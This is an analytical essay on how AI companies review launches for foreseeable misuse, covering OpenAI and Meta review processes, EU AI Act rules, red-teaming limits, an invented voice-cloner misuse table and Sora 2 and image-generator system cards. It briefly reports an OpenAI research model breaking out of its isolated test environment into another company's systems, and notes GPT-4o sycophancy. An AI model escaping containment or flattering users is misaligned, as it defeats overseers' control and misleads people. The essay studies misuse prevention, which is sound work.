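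OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, and to act on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This is the right rule, but OpenAI did not say who could invoke it, or who had made the decision in April. Outsiders can check a more modest promise from the same post, to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. They have no comparable way to check whether testers can now stop a launch, because they would not see a blocked update.

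### Meta's automated reviews

Meta's reviewers had the power to stop a launch, but in spring 2025 the company began taking most decisions away from them. Until then, a change to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp could not go out to billions of users without approval from human risk assessors. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR article based on internal documents, reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90 percent of these assessments.

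Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and requirements, and the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements before launch. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or where the team wants more advice. But human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether a project gets it.

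Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny, and therefore more harm. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She thought automation could remove duplicated effort and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need it, as long as people checked the system.

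Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. But the documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Many changes in those areas are trivial, so Meta's reply could still be true. That depends on who identifies the trivial changes, and the process left much of that to the product team. According to EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*, which cites the technology publication The Information, Meta's privacy teams might also lose their say in whether to delay a launch.

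A questionnaire is a sensible way to begin a review, and software can read the answers more consistently than a tired employee can, but what happens when the answers are wrong matters more. In the swimwear example, the team would honestly report a small change and get a quick approval. Under the old system, someone else would have had a chance to question it.

Meta went further in October 2025, when it cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Most of those laid off had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which cites The New York Times. Michel Protti, who runs product compliance and privacy, told staff that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more automated process had made the results more accurate. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* found this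 plausible because, after years of rapid hiring, layoffs and acquisitions, Meta may simply have tidied up its procedures and needed fewer people to run them.

By March 2026 Meta had widened its privacy reviews into a company-wide programme that also covers safety and security. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, describes manual work as "the fallback" and says that in most cases AI makes the first pass and experts check its accuracy. The system now also scans product proposals and checks code for problems as engineers write it. This answers part of the earlier criticism, because a reviewer that can read the code relies less on the team's description of it. AI models have also improved much since the critics spoke, and a current one might well identify misuses that a product team would miss.

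The objection about authority remains, because Protti says that Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year but not how many reach a person before launch or how many launches a reviewer has delayed. Suppose the total is 30,000 and software decides 90 percent of them. People would then decide 3,000, or about twelve every working day. If the software wrongly approved one in a thousand of its 27,000 cases, 27 launches a year would go out with a serious risk that no person had considered. Double-checking would prevent this if it came before the launch and covered every case. If experts only sampled past decisions, they would find some of the 27 after the harm had begun.

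Outside pressure has helped keep human review at Meta. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required the company to review its products for privacy. Meta later paid $5 billion for violating that agreement, under a settlement that added stricter controls. Allyn and Bond also found that decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, which suggests that the EU's stricter laws had some effect. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta now disputes the FTC's jurisdiction over the settlement, arguing that only a federal court in Washington has it.

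### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI tightened its internal reviews in 2026, after one of its research models broke out of an isolated test environment in July and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides the life of an advanced model into research, staff use and public release. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop the training or withhold the release.

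The first move is a big step because a model in research runs in isolation, whereas one that staff use for their work can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore first tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. It then monitors everything the model does for staff. Before release, it reviews the alerts from that period, runs more tests, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

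Reviewing at each stage gives reviewers more than one chance to object, and later reviews can draw on real use. A company could review a feature in stages by giving it to employees first. But employees are a poor sample of the people who would misuse it, since few will try to make a fake nude of a colleague on a system their employer monitors. Weeks of staff use without incident are therefore better evidence of the model's own behaviour, OpenAI's main concern after July, than of what strangers will do with it.

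The final decision also stays with the people who want to launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different parts of the company, can recommend anything from approving a release to asking for more tests or stronger protection, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that the company's leadership can approve or reject that advice, and that a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The November rules do not oblige the group to check the decisions at each stage, since they say only that it "may" do so, according to 日本時事新聞.

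The board committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports early signs that the nonprofit is not overseeing the company as closely as it should and may lack the staff and access to do so. A board that relies on management for information will find it hard to overrule management. The campaign acknowledges that much of the relevant information about the nonprofit's oversight is not public.

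Reviewers also need enough time. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, a safety executive at the company, responded that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". That may be true of tests that a computer can run and score, but automation does not give people more time to talk to a model, and the unease about GPT-4o came from people who had talked to it for a long time.

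### The minimum powers of a launch committee

A launch committee needs enough power to delay a launch and to make whoever overrules it take responsibility. It does not need the final say, because in most companies the chief executive can overrule anyone regardless of the written procedure, and a committee with an absolute veto might hesitate to use it. The table lists the minimum requirements, with the evidence that an employee or auditor could ask to see.

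| Power | Evidence that the committee has it |
|---|---|
| Hold a launch until the team answers a specific question, even if the concern is only qualitative | The release system will not publish the feature while a hold is open |
| Call in any launch, including one that the team or an automated system has passed | A list of launches that the committee picked for itself |
| Try the working product and read the testers' original notes | Members' accounts on the test version, with dates before the decision |
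| Judge without a stake in the result | No member works on the product or earns a bonus for launching on time |
| Take a fixed time, with the launch on hold until the committee decides | Dates of each request and decision |
| Force any override into writing, from a named executive who gives reasons | The overrides themselves, or a signed statement that there were none |
| Reopen the decision after launch | A record of features that the company changed or withdrew at the committee's request |

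The fixed time gives product teams the guaranteed deadline that Bloomfield and colleagues want for scientists, and the override gives them a kind of appeal, though not to an independent judge. The launch has to stay on hold if the deadline passes, because otherwise a team could get its feature released by answering questions slowly. Two working days for a first look and two weeks for a full review would be reasonable for most features, but a chatbot update that might help someone build a weapon needs longer.

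With these powers, the testers who found GPT-4o "slightly off" could have asked for a hold, and an executive who wanted to launch anyway would have had to sign for that decision. At Meta, the right to call in any launch for review would matter most, because a person could then examine a project that neither the team nor the software had flagged as risky.

The number of refusals is a poor guide to whether a committee has power. The P3CO reviewers turned nothing down, yet one team switched to safer methods. A good committee may change many launches without cancelling any, but its record should include some changes that the product team did not want. If every review ended in approval on the planned date, with no new conditions, the committee was probably a formality.

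People outside the company will seldom see these records, but they can ask who may delay a launch and when someone last did. "Our experts review every product" answers neither question. An account of one delayed launch, with the concern, the dates and what changed as a result, would be much better evidence. So would a report from outside assessors who have worked inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a trial of this arrangement with four organisations, which began in November 2026.

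## Identifying misuse before release

A committee that can delay a launch needs to know which misuses to ask about. It cannot test every imaginable misuse, and waiting for victims to complain would be too late. It needs a standard for which misuses a company should foresee, and then evidence about what the feature could help people do if they misused it.

### What makes misuse foreseeable

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or interaction with other systems. The intended purpose is whatever the company states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company therefore can't ignore other uses by describing its product narrowly. If it sells a voice cloner only for copying the user's own voice, copying anyone else's is misuse, and the company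 has to consider how likely people are to do it.

The definition does not require malice, so it covers carelessness and curiosity as well as crime. The European Commission's *Recital 65*, an explanatory passage of the same law, refers to "readily predictable human behaviour" in the context of the particular system. It concerns high-risk systems, a legal category that excludes most image editors and voice cloners. The main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

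One part of the law already applies the idea to ordinary features. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI-generated sexual material of real people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material, in audio as well as pictures. The ban took effect on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also applies to tools built for other purposes if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of their design, capabilities or user functions, and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The rule excludes results that nobody can repeat and results that take significant technical modification, but a company must allow for people who get around its filters by easier means.

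None of this tells a reviewer how to decide what is foreseeable, and biosecurity officials had the same trouble with "reasonably anticipated" in P3CO. In practice a reviewer can have three grounds for putting a misuse on the list:

1. It has already happened with a similar tool.
2. It follows directly from the function. An editor that can change the clothes in a photograph can probably remove them.
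3. It is only conceivable. Somebody can describe it, but it depends on abilities the feature lacks or on a misuser nobody has reason to expect.

Either of the first two is enough to make a misuse foreseeable. A misuse that is only conceivable belongs in the notes, because a later version of the feature may add what the misuse now lacks.

Finding precedents for misuse requires searching complaints, court cases, incident databases and the company's own moderation records. To identify misuse that follows from a feature's function, reviewers only need to describe the feature plainly and leave out its good purpose. For example, "It reads any text aloud in the voice of anyone you have a recording of" readily brings fraud to mind, whereas "It gives people back their voice" does not.

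Software can help search for precedents. In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) describe a program that takes a product description and a type of risk, searches the web, and judges whether the evidence connects the two. They tested it on 200 descriptions based on real incidents, and it recognised the risk in 177 or 196 of them, depending on how they worded the claim. But a search will find little about a new danger, and the program treats a lack of evidence the same as evidence against the risk. In one test, it rejected the risk for a tool that predicts house prices because it found research on accurate predictors, even though inaccurate predictions had caused the real product to fail. Reviewers can therefore use such a search to add misuses to the list, but not to remove them.

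### Whether developers think of misuse unprompted

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), a small American company that used AI to look for new medicines reported that it had overlooked an obvious misuse of its software. According to Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, the organisers of a Swiss government institute's conference had invited the company's researchers to consider security concerns in their field. The researchers asked whether their software could help someone design a chemical weapon only after that invitation. They tested this on a computer only and found that it could. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presents the paper, which one of the university's academics co-wrote, as a "wake-up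 call" for companies in the field. Urbina and colleagues asked how many of the hundreds of firms with similar software had "even considered" misuse.

These researchers knew as much as anyone about what makes a compound harmful, so they could have seen the danger without new expertise if someone had asked about misuse. But one company's experience can't show how common the oversight was. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) also objected that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. That raises a fair question about how much the software would add, but it has no bearing on whether anyone at the company had thought about misuse.

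*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, conducted between April and June 2022, of people who work on language technology. Of 256 participants, 48 completed it, most of them academics and nearly all in Europe or North America. While 77 percent said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, only 46 percent thought about it often or always. Nearly a third (31.8 percent) took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. The most common precaution, taken by 22.7 percent, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Respondents discussed dual use mostly while choosing a project or writing it up, and less after submitting the paper.

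With 48 answers, these percentages are rough. Kaffee and colleagues also suspect that people interested in misuse were more likely to finish the survey, in which case the field as a whole probably paid it less attention. (One respondent who did finish wrote, "Please don't ruin science.")

They used the answers to draw up a checklist of eight questions. The first asks whether researchers have stated the intended use of what they made. Four more ask whether anyone could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress groups of people, or to manipulate people. The last three ask whether the researchers used the help available to limit misuse, whether their institution gave them relevant ethics training, and whether an ethics board approved the work.

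The checklist would have prompted the drug researchers to think about weapons, but it is less useful for reviewing a voice cloner. Respondents had named crime among possible harms, but Kaffee and colleagues left it out because they considered it too broad and partly covered by the other questions. A team could therefore answer all eight questions without mentioning fraud.

Both accounts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and neither describes a large AI company today. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) report in *The PPOu Framework* that by 2024 such companies were employing specialised teams to look for misuse. Somebody at those companies now thinks about misuse, but the companies may still overlook a particular kind or fail to test for it, much as OpenAI did with sycophancy in GPT-4o.

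### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework*, a conference paper by a Georgetown University researcher and an OpenAI employee, divides the assessment of a misuse into three stages. "PPOu" abbreviates the names of the stages.

| Stage | Question | Evidence needed | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do this at all? | Attempts by human testers or by other AI models | Whether testers who failed would have succeeded with more skill, time or tools |
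| Performance | How well does it do it, compared with other means? | Benchmarks, experiments with people, cost comparisons | Whether the results hold outside the test, with real criminals |
| Observed use | Do people do it? | Monitoring of users, investigations by journalists, incident databases | How much nobody detects, and whether the next system will attract the same misuse |

One successful attempt is enough to show that a misuse is plausible. Goldstein and Sastry would also count a near miss, because users may soon find a way to make the misuse work. A voice cloner that produces a slightly robotic copy today should count at this stage as a plausible tool for fraud.

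A plausible misuse may still be a poor choice for the misuser. In a 2023 exercise that drew much attention from policymakers, students got a chatbot to suggest pathogens that could cause a pandemic. But nobody had checked whether they would have done as well with a search engine, and later studies that made such comparisons had less clear results. Performance testing measures this difference, called uplift, as well as cost, reliability and ease of use. Experiments can measure some of this in realistic conditions. Researchers sent letters, some written by people and some by a language model, to 7,132 American state legislators. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often, so someone could plausibly use a model to fake public opinion. Ethics limits such experiments, since researchers cannot give fraudsters a new tool to measure how much they steal with it.

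Observed use is the most direct of the three kinds of evidence, and it can overturn the other two. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police. Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording what the misuse was, who was responsible and how often it happened, since any of these may differ from what testers expected.

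Before launch, no one has used the feature, so this evidence must come from earlier versions, rival products or a small trial. A rival's record is useful but incomplete, because undetected misuse may differ from the misuse that was detected. A review can therefore complete the plausibility stage and much of the performance stage, and rely on these other sources for the rest. After launch, the company should use what it observes to start new rounds of testing.

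### The limits of red teaming and benchmarks

A red team can prove that a feature is capable of harm by getting it to do something harmful, but failing to do so proves much less, because the model may have an ability that testers haven't found how to bring out. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. In one study, telling a model to take a deep breath before a task improved its results. Testers can be more confident that a model lacks a harmful ability if they train it further on the task and it still fails. But this means making a more dangerous model in order to study the danger, which Goldstein and Sastry compare to gain-of-function research. The model then needs to be contained, as the pathogens in that research are.

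A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. It is easy to run and repeat, so it is good at detecting when an update has weakened a filter. But the answers may have been in the model's training data, developers may tune the model to the test, and a high or low score may not predict much about real use. For example, a benchmark that measures how closely a copied voice matches the original can't show whether a frightened mother would notice the difference.

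Neither method finds a misuse that nobody has named. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of an AI system that can imitate voices and operate a radio. Unless someone asks whether the system could interfere with air traffic control, testers may never look for the abilities it would need or check whether pilots would be fooled.

Testers usually work from a list of possible misuses, and their results cover only what is on it. Employees may know nothing about a particular crime, think alike, or play down a risk because they believe the company wants to release the feature. Analysts also tend to assume that others would misuse a tool the way they would themselves. Outside testers know about more kinds of harm, though a confidentiality agreement may stop them from speaking publicly about what they find. AI models can try thousands of variations on a known misuse more cheaply than people can, but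 this does not help find an important misuse that their instructions leave out.

Listing possible misuses deserves more effort. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking experts from different fields, studying past incidents, consulting published catalogues of risks, noting policymakers' concerns, and analysing where a system is vulnerable. For a consumer feature, the best experts may be people who deal with victims, such as a fraud investigator or a counsellor at a domestic abuse helpline. They should see the working feature before they see the company's list, so that the list doesn't influence what they look for. A day of red teaming with no assigned targets is also worthwhile. To judge later how thorough the search was, a reviewer can ask which misuses were identified by people outside the product team.

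### An invented voice cloner

Suppose a company has an app that reads text aloud in stock voices. Its new feature copies a voice from a short recording and reads any text in that voice. The company built the feature for people who are losing their speech and for authors who want to narrate their own books. Anyone with a free account can use it after ticking a box to confirm that the speaker has agreed. The app produces recordings and cannot hold a live conversation.

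The "volunteers" in the table have agreed to the test in writing, but the app has no record of it.

| Likely misuser | Aim | Tools they already have | What the feature adds | Test to run | Result that requires action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Get money from a worried relative | Text messages and calls from a stranger | A voice the relative knows | Play real and copied messages to volunteers' relatives | Relatives often take the copy for the real person |
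| Fraudster | Get an employee to make a payment | Fake emails | The manager's voice, to support the email | Try to copy volunteers' voices | The app makes the copy |
| Account thief | Pass a bank's voice check | Stolen personal details | A copy of the customer's voice | Try copies on a bank's test system, with its permission | Any copy passes |
| Former partner | Humiliate someone with sexual audio | Fake pictures and written stories | The person's own voice | Request such audio in volunteers' voices | The app produces it more than once |
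| Political trickster | Make a candidate seem to say something damaging | Misleading edits and impressionists | Any sentence, in minutes, without skill | Try to copy well-known politicians | The app makes the copy |
| Pupil | Get a teacher into trouble | Rumours and written accusations | A recording that sounds like proof | Ask head teachers how they would respond, and try to trace a test recording | Schools would act on it, and the company cannot trace it |
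| Nuisance caller | Send recorded adverts to thousands of people | The app's stock voices | Nothing | None | None |
| Joker | Make a friend seem to praise a rival football team | A bad impression | A better joke | None | None |
| Saboteur | Confuse pilots with false instructions | A radio and their own voice | Very little, since a recording cannot answer a pilot | None, unless the app gains live speech | Not applicable yet |

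For the first fraudster, someone on the team can check plausibility in an afternoon by making a copy of a voice and listening to it. The relatives' test then measures performance. It probably makes the feature look safer than it is, because people who know they are in a test listen for a fake, whereas a parent who has just heard that a child is in trouble may not. If the relatives are often fooled anyway, that is strong evidence of a problem, but their spotting most of the copies would be only weak evidence that real victims would too. The company can find observed use in complaints about earlier voice cloners.

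Trying to copy a volunteer's voice tests several entries at once, because the fraudsters, the former partner and the trickster all need to copy a voice without its owner's consent. A tick box will fail this test, and in the former partner's case that failure is also a legal problem. The European Union regulation expressly covers realistic depictions of a person's voice and requires technical measures that "reliably prevent" the banned material, and it would be hard to argue that a tick box does that.

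### The objection that people can misuse anything

A product team might respond to this table by saying that people can misuse anything, including a telephone. That is true, and it is a good reason not to ask simply whether misuse is possible. Four questions in the *Thorny Roses* checklist take that form, and a pessimistic reviewer could answer yes to all of them for a spelling corrector.

AI models can overstate risks too. Tirupathi and colleagues also gave an ordinary language model 120 pairs of products and unrelated risks, each with a statement that the risk did not apply. The model rejected 55 of these statements, while their own program rejected 11. When the statement was that the risk did apply, the two did about equally badly, wrongly accepting 32 and 33. Another AI model had written the unrelated pairs, so some of the rejections may have been reasonable. Still, a reviewer who asks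 a chatbot for possible misuses should expect to remove some that don't apply.

The table makes cutting easier because every entry has to name a person, an aim and something the feature adds. Three entries can go:

- **The nuisance caller**, because the feature adds nothing. The stock voices already do the job, and a stranger's voice would not sell more double glazing.
- **The joker**, because the harm is too small. If the joke becomes a campaign against a classmate, it belongs with the pupil's fake recording.
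- **The saboteur**, because the misuse is only conceivable. The app has no live speech and no access to a radio. The reviewer should keep a note of the reason, since a later version that can hold a conversation would remove half of it.

Reviewers could also rule out the account thief if banks where the company plans to launch no longer accept a voice as proof of identity. The company could check this with a few phone calls.

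Two other reasons for dropping an entry are weaker than they sound. One is that the terms of service forbid the misuse, but a fraudster will ignore them. For practices the AI Act prohibits, the European Commission expects companies to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse as well as exclude those practices in their terms, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). The other reason is that nobody has complained, but victims of a copied voice may never learn which app produced it.

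The entry should stay in the table even though other voice cloners exist, which is the most tempting reason to remove it. A free app with a large audience will reach people who would never have looked for a cloner, including the pupil and the former partner. The argument for removal resembles von Csefalvay's point about chemical weapons and has some merit, because a misuser has little reason to switch to a tool that offers no advantage. The committee can take rival products into account by listing them in the column of existing tools.

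## What companies publish about misuse when they launch

After testing, a review team should have a list of likely misuses and a record of how often the feature allowed each one. The company then decides how much of this to publish. This choice matters because outsiders seldom see any other evidence that a review took place.

Companies usually advertise a launch with an announcement, and some also publish a system card, a document that describes a model or feature, its tests and its known risks. Nobody has set a standard for these cards. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares what the large developers publish. OpenAI and Anthropic describe safety tests in their cards, Microsoft writes "Transparency Notes", and Google relies on model cards and separate safety guides. Meta has a library of 22 cards, many of which explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram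 choose what to show them. A card of that kind for an AI video feed, such as Meta's Vibes, would help a viewer understand why a clip appeared, but it would not help anyone judge how easily a user could make a humiliating clip of a classmate.

The title of a document is therefore a poor guide to its contents. Five questions get further:

1. Did the company name specific misuses?
2. Did it test for them?
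3. Did it publish failure rates?
4. Did the results change the product?
5. Did it state what would have stopped the launch?

### Sora 2 and ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates video with sound, on September 30, 2025, together with a social app for sharing the videos. ChatGPT Images 2.5, which generates and edits pictures, followed on September 8, 2026. The company published a system card for each.

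| Question | Sora 2 | ChatGPT Images 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Named specific misuses? | Yes, including use of a person's likeness without consent, misleading videos, impersonation and scams | Yes, more convincing political and sexual deepfakes of real people |
| Tested for them? | Partly. Testers tried to misuse likenesses and to produce several kinds of forbidden content | Partly. The tests include deepfakes, but mixed in with other things |
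| Published failure rates? | Yes, for six categories, but none for impersonation or fraud | Yes, for nine categories, but none for deepfakes alone |
| Changed the product because of the results? | Yes, by adjusting filters, but without linking any change to a particular result | No specific change reported |
| Stated what would have stopped the launch? | No | Not for deepfakes |

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) begins its list of dangers with videos that use someone's likeness without consent and videos that mislead people. The *Sora System Card*, which OpenAI wrote for the previous version, had already listed misuse of likeness and misleading or explicit video among the possible risks.

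Outside testers tried to get Sora 2 to produce forbidden material in areas such as sexual content, extremism, political persuasion and the use of people's likenesses. OpenAI also gathered thousands of hostile prompts, ran them through a version of the model built to comply with every request, and found that its filters caught 98.4 percent of sexual material that used a person's likeness and 95.1 percent of violent material. The filters left harmless material in those two categories alone 97.6 and 97.0 percent of the time, respectively. This second measure is worth publishing because a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on the first.

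A catch rate of 98.4 percent is less reassuring if people can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 1.6 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried fifty times would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that has caught one request will probably catch a similar one, and a company can suspend the account. But OpenAI gives no figure for people who try repeatedly, as someone with a grudge is likely to do.

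The larger gap concerns deception. OpenAI's rules for Sora forbid impersonation, scams and fraud, but the card contains no result for any of them. OpenAI explains that some deceptive content depends heavily on context and is hard for filters to detect. That is fair, since the same video of a man asking for money could be a scene from a comedy or an attempt to defraud his mother. OpenAI relies instead on a moving watermark and on hidden data that records where a video came from. But it could have tested those too, by showing people watermarked clips and asking whether they believed the clips were real.

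The strongest precautions in OpenAI's system card for Sora 2 are restrictions on the product. At launch, people needed an invitation to use it. They could not upload videos of any kind or photographs showing a realistic person, or request a video of a public figure. Other real people could appear only if they had agreed through a feature called "cameo". These restrictions made Sora 2 less useful and less fun, so OpenAI evidently took the danger seriously. But OpenAI does not connect any of them to a test result, so a reader can't tell whether the tests led to them or OpenAI had already planned them.

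OpenAI's two documents for Images 2.5 describe the same improvement very differently. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) says that the model is better at working from photographs and that the subjects "look more recognizable". The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) warns that greater realism could, without safeguards, make deepfakes of real people more convincing. The announcement's four sentences on safety do not name any misuse, though the last one links to the card. Someone who read only the announcement might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had hardly thought about misuse.

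The card reports a test with prompts written to produce forbidden images. With Sunburst, the more precise of the two new models, 1.09 percent of the prompts led to an unsafe image that a user would have seen. The figure was 1.41 percent for Flare, the faster model, and 1.64 percent for Images 2.0, the previous version. OpenAI was right to use its previous version as the baseline.

The differences are smaller than they look. OpenAI notes that none of the changes in this measure is statistically significant, which applies to the improvements as well as the increases. Some of the categories must also be small. For extremism, the rate fell from 2.56 percent to zero, which would fit a drop from one failure in 39 prompts to none. For help with wrongdoing, the rate rose from 2.45 percent to 2.86 percent with Sunburst and 3.27 percent with Flare, which would fit six, seven and eight failures in 245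 prompts.

Deepfakes are the only new danger OpenAI names for Images 2.5, but the card has no separate category for them. Some would count as sexual or political images. Others fall under "Other", which includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" along with religious satire and attempts to trick the filters. The card gives a single failure rate for that whole category, 1.64 percent for Sunburst, so readers cannot tell how often the editor will make a compromising picture of a real person.

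The tests also leave out prompt sharing. Users can now share the prompt behind a picture so that others can apply it to their own photographs. The announcement links to one that was going viral, which shows people as they might have looked in the 1980s. A prompt for humiliating someone could spread in the same way if it got past the filters. OpenAI mentions shared prompts only in the card's introduction, as a benefit.

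OpenAI came closest to setting a stopping rule for dangers that are less typical of an image editor. It tested whether the new models could answer difficult questions about biology and hacking by writing the answers inside a picture. Neither reached the "High" threshold at which the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards, but OpenAI applied the biological safeguards anyway. For deepfakes, a much more likely misuse, it doesn't say what failure rate would have been too high. Without a limit, a bad result only prompts discussion, as the testers' unease did before the GPT-4o update.

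### Misuse in the first weeks

Three days after Sora 2 came out, some users had found ways around its protections, according to Newsio's *OpenAI's Sora 2 is putting safety and censorship to the test* (2025). Newsio is a minor outlet, and it would not be surprising for a few of Sora 2's many users to succeed.

A Sora user had allowed strangers to reuse their likeness, and within weeks of the launch someone had put it into fetish videos. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, thought the problem might be impossible to solve, because there are so many fetishes that it is hard to imagine a filter recognising them all.

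OpenAI had listed misuse of likeness as a risk in advance and had measured how well its filters caught sexual material of this kind. But a video can serve a fetish without any nudity, so a filter might well let it through. The consent rule did not help either, because the user had consented to appear in strangers' videos, though not in ones like these. OpenAI missed this case, which a reviewer could have foreseen by asking what strangers would do with a face they had permission to use.

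The restrictions on public figures seem to have worked better. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself*, the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, prompted six generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest. Sora was highly restricted, ChatGPT's image generator at the time allowed requests for about half of the people, and Grok allowed anything.

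OpenAI later relaxed one of its launch restrictions. SecurityBrief UK, a technology news site, reported that users could turn photographs of family and friends into videos if they attested that the people had agreed. OpenAI moderated these videos more strictly than those made through the cameo feature, and they always carried a watermark when shared. Even so, this attestation is not much stronger than the tick box on the invented voice cloner. The change also meant that the 2025 card no longer described the product accurately. In March 2026, OpenAI published a further overview of Sora's safeguards, which Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026) summarises.

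Two organisations tested ChatGPT in October 2026, before the US midterm elections, and got very different results. OpenAI's newest image generator at the time was Images 2.5. One of them, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, repeated its earlier requests for pictures that supported false claims about elections. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that ChatGPT consistently responded with cartoons, whereas it had occasionally produced realistic fakes before. The centre tested six image generators, and *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company showed real safety improvements.

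NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new image generator had produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. In December it published *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026), about fake front pages of real newspapers carrying false claims about European leaders.

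Both organisations may be right, because a filter that reacts to claims of election fraud need not react to a false story about a candidate. NewsGuard's 80 percent is harder to reconcile with the figure in OpenAI's card, where only 0.35 percent of political prompts led Sunburst to show an unsafe image. The gap is too wide to be chance and probably comes from what each side counted. OpenAI classified the result of 90.4 percent of its political prompts as a safe image, meaning that the model answered a hostile prompt with a picture that broke no rules. NewsGuard counted pictures that advanced a falsehood. The same picture of a candidate could pass OpenAI's test and fail NewsGuard's, so a failure rate is hard to interpret unless the company gives a few examples of what it counted as failure.

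Before the launch, OpenAI had named political deepfakes of real people, which covers the false pictures of candidates, but it had not specifically mentioned forged newspaper pages. Both findings come from tests, not from observed use. Companies are better placed to report on actual use because they can monitor their users. In October OpenAI disclosed that it had caught Iranian operatives using ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets, as Ahmed notes.

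### Google and Meta

Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator in its Gemini assistant, on November 20, 2025. Less than two weeks later, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) reported in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* that when NewsGuard asked the generator to illustrate 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands, it illustrated all of them.

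Google could easily have run this test before the launch. Perhaps it did, and decided that the result was acceptable. A picture of something that never happened is not always misuse, and satirists and designers of novel covers often need such pictures. But a company that has made this decision can explain it in a paragraph, and outsiders would learn more from that than from another page of sample pictures.

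Google has since added another generator to the series, Nano Banana 2, announced in early 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. Google's safeguards have changed too. In the spring, Gemini put a visible watermark on the pictures it made for the Brennan Center, but by October it had stopped. Meta AI refused in April to make a picture of a fake executive order on voting by mail, but made one in October, although some of the text was garbled.

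A user would hardly notice either change, and a safety document written for launch would not cover it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a card that developers keep up to date, with an identifying number for each safety problem they have fixed, much as the software industry already does for security flaws. Readers could then see when a safeguard had changed, but if the record were voluntary, they would still depend on the company to report changes for the worse.

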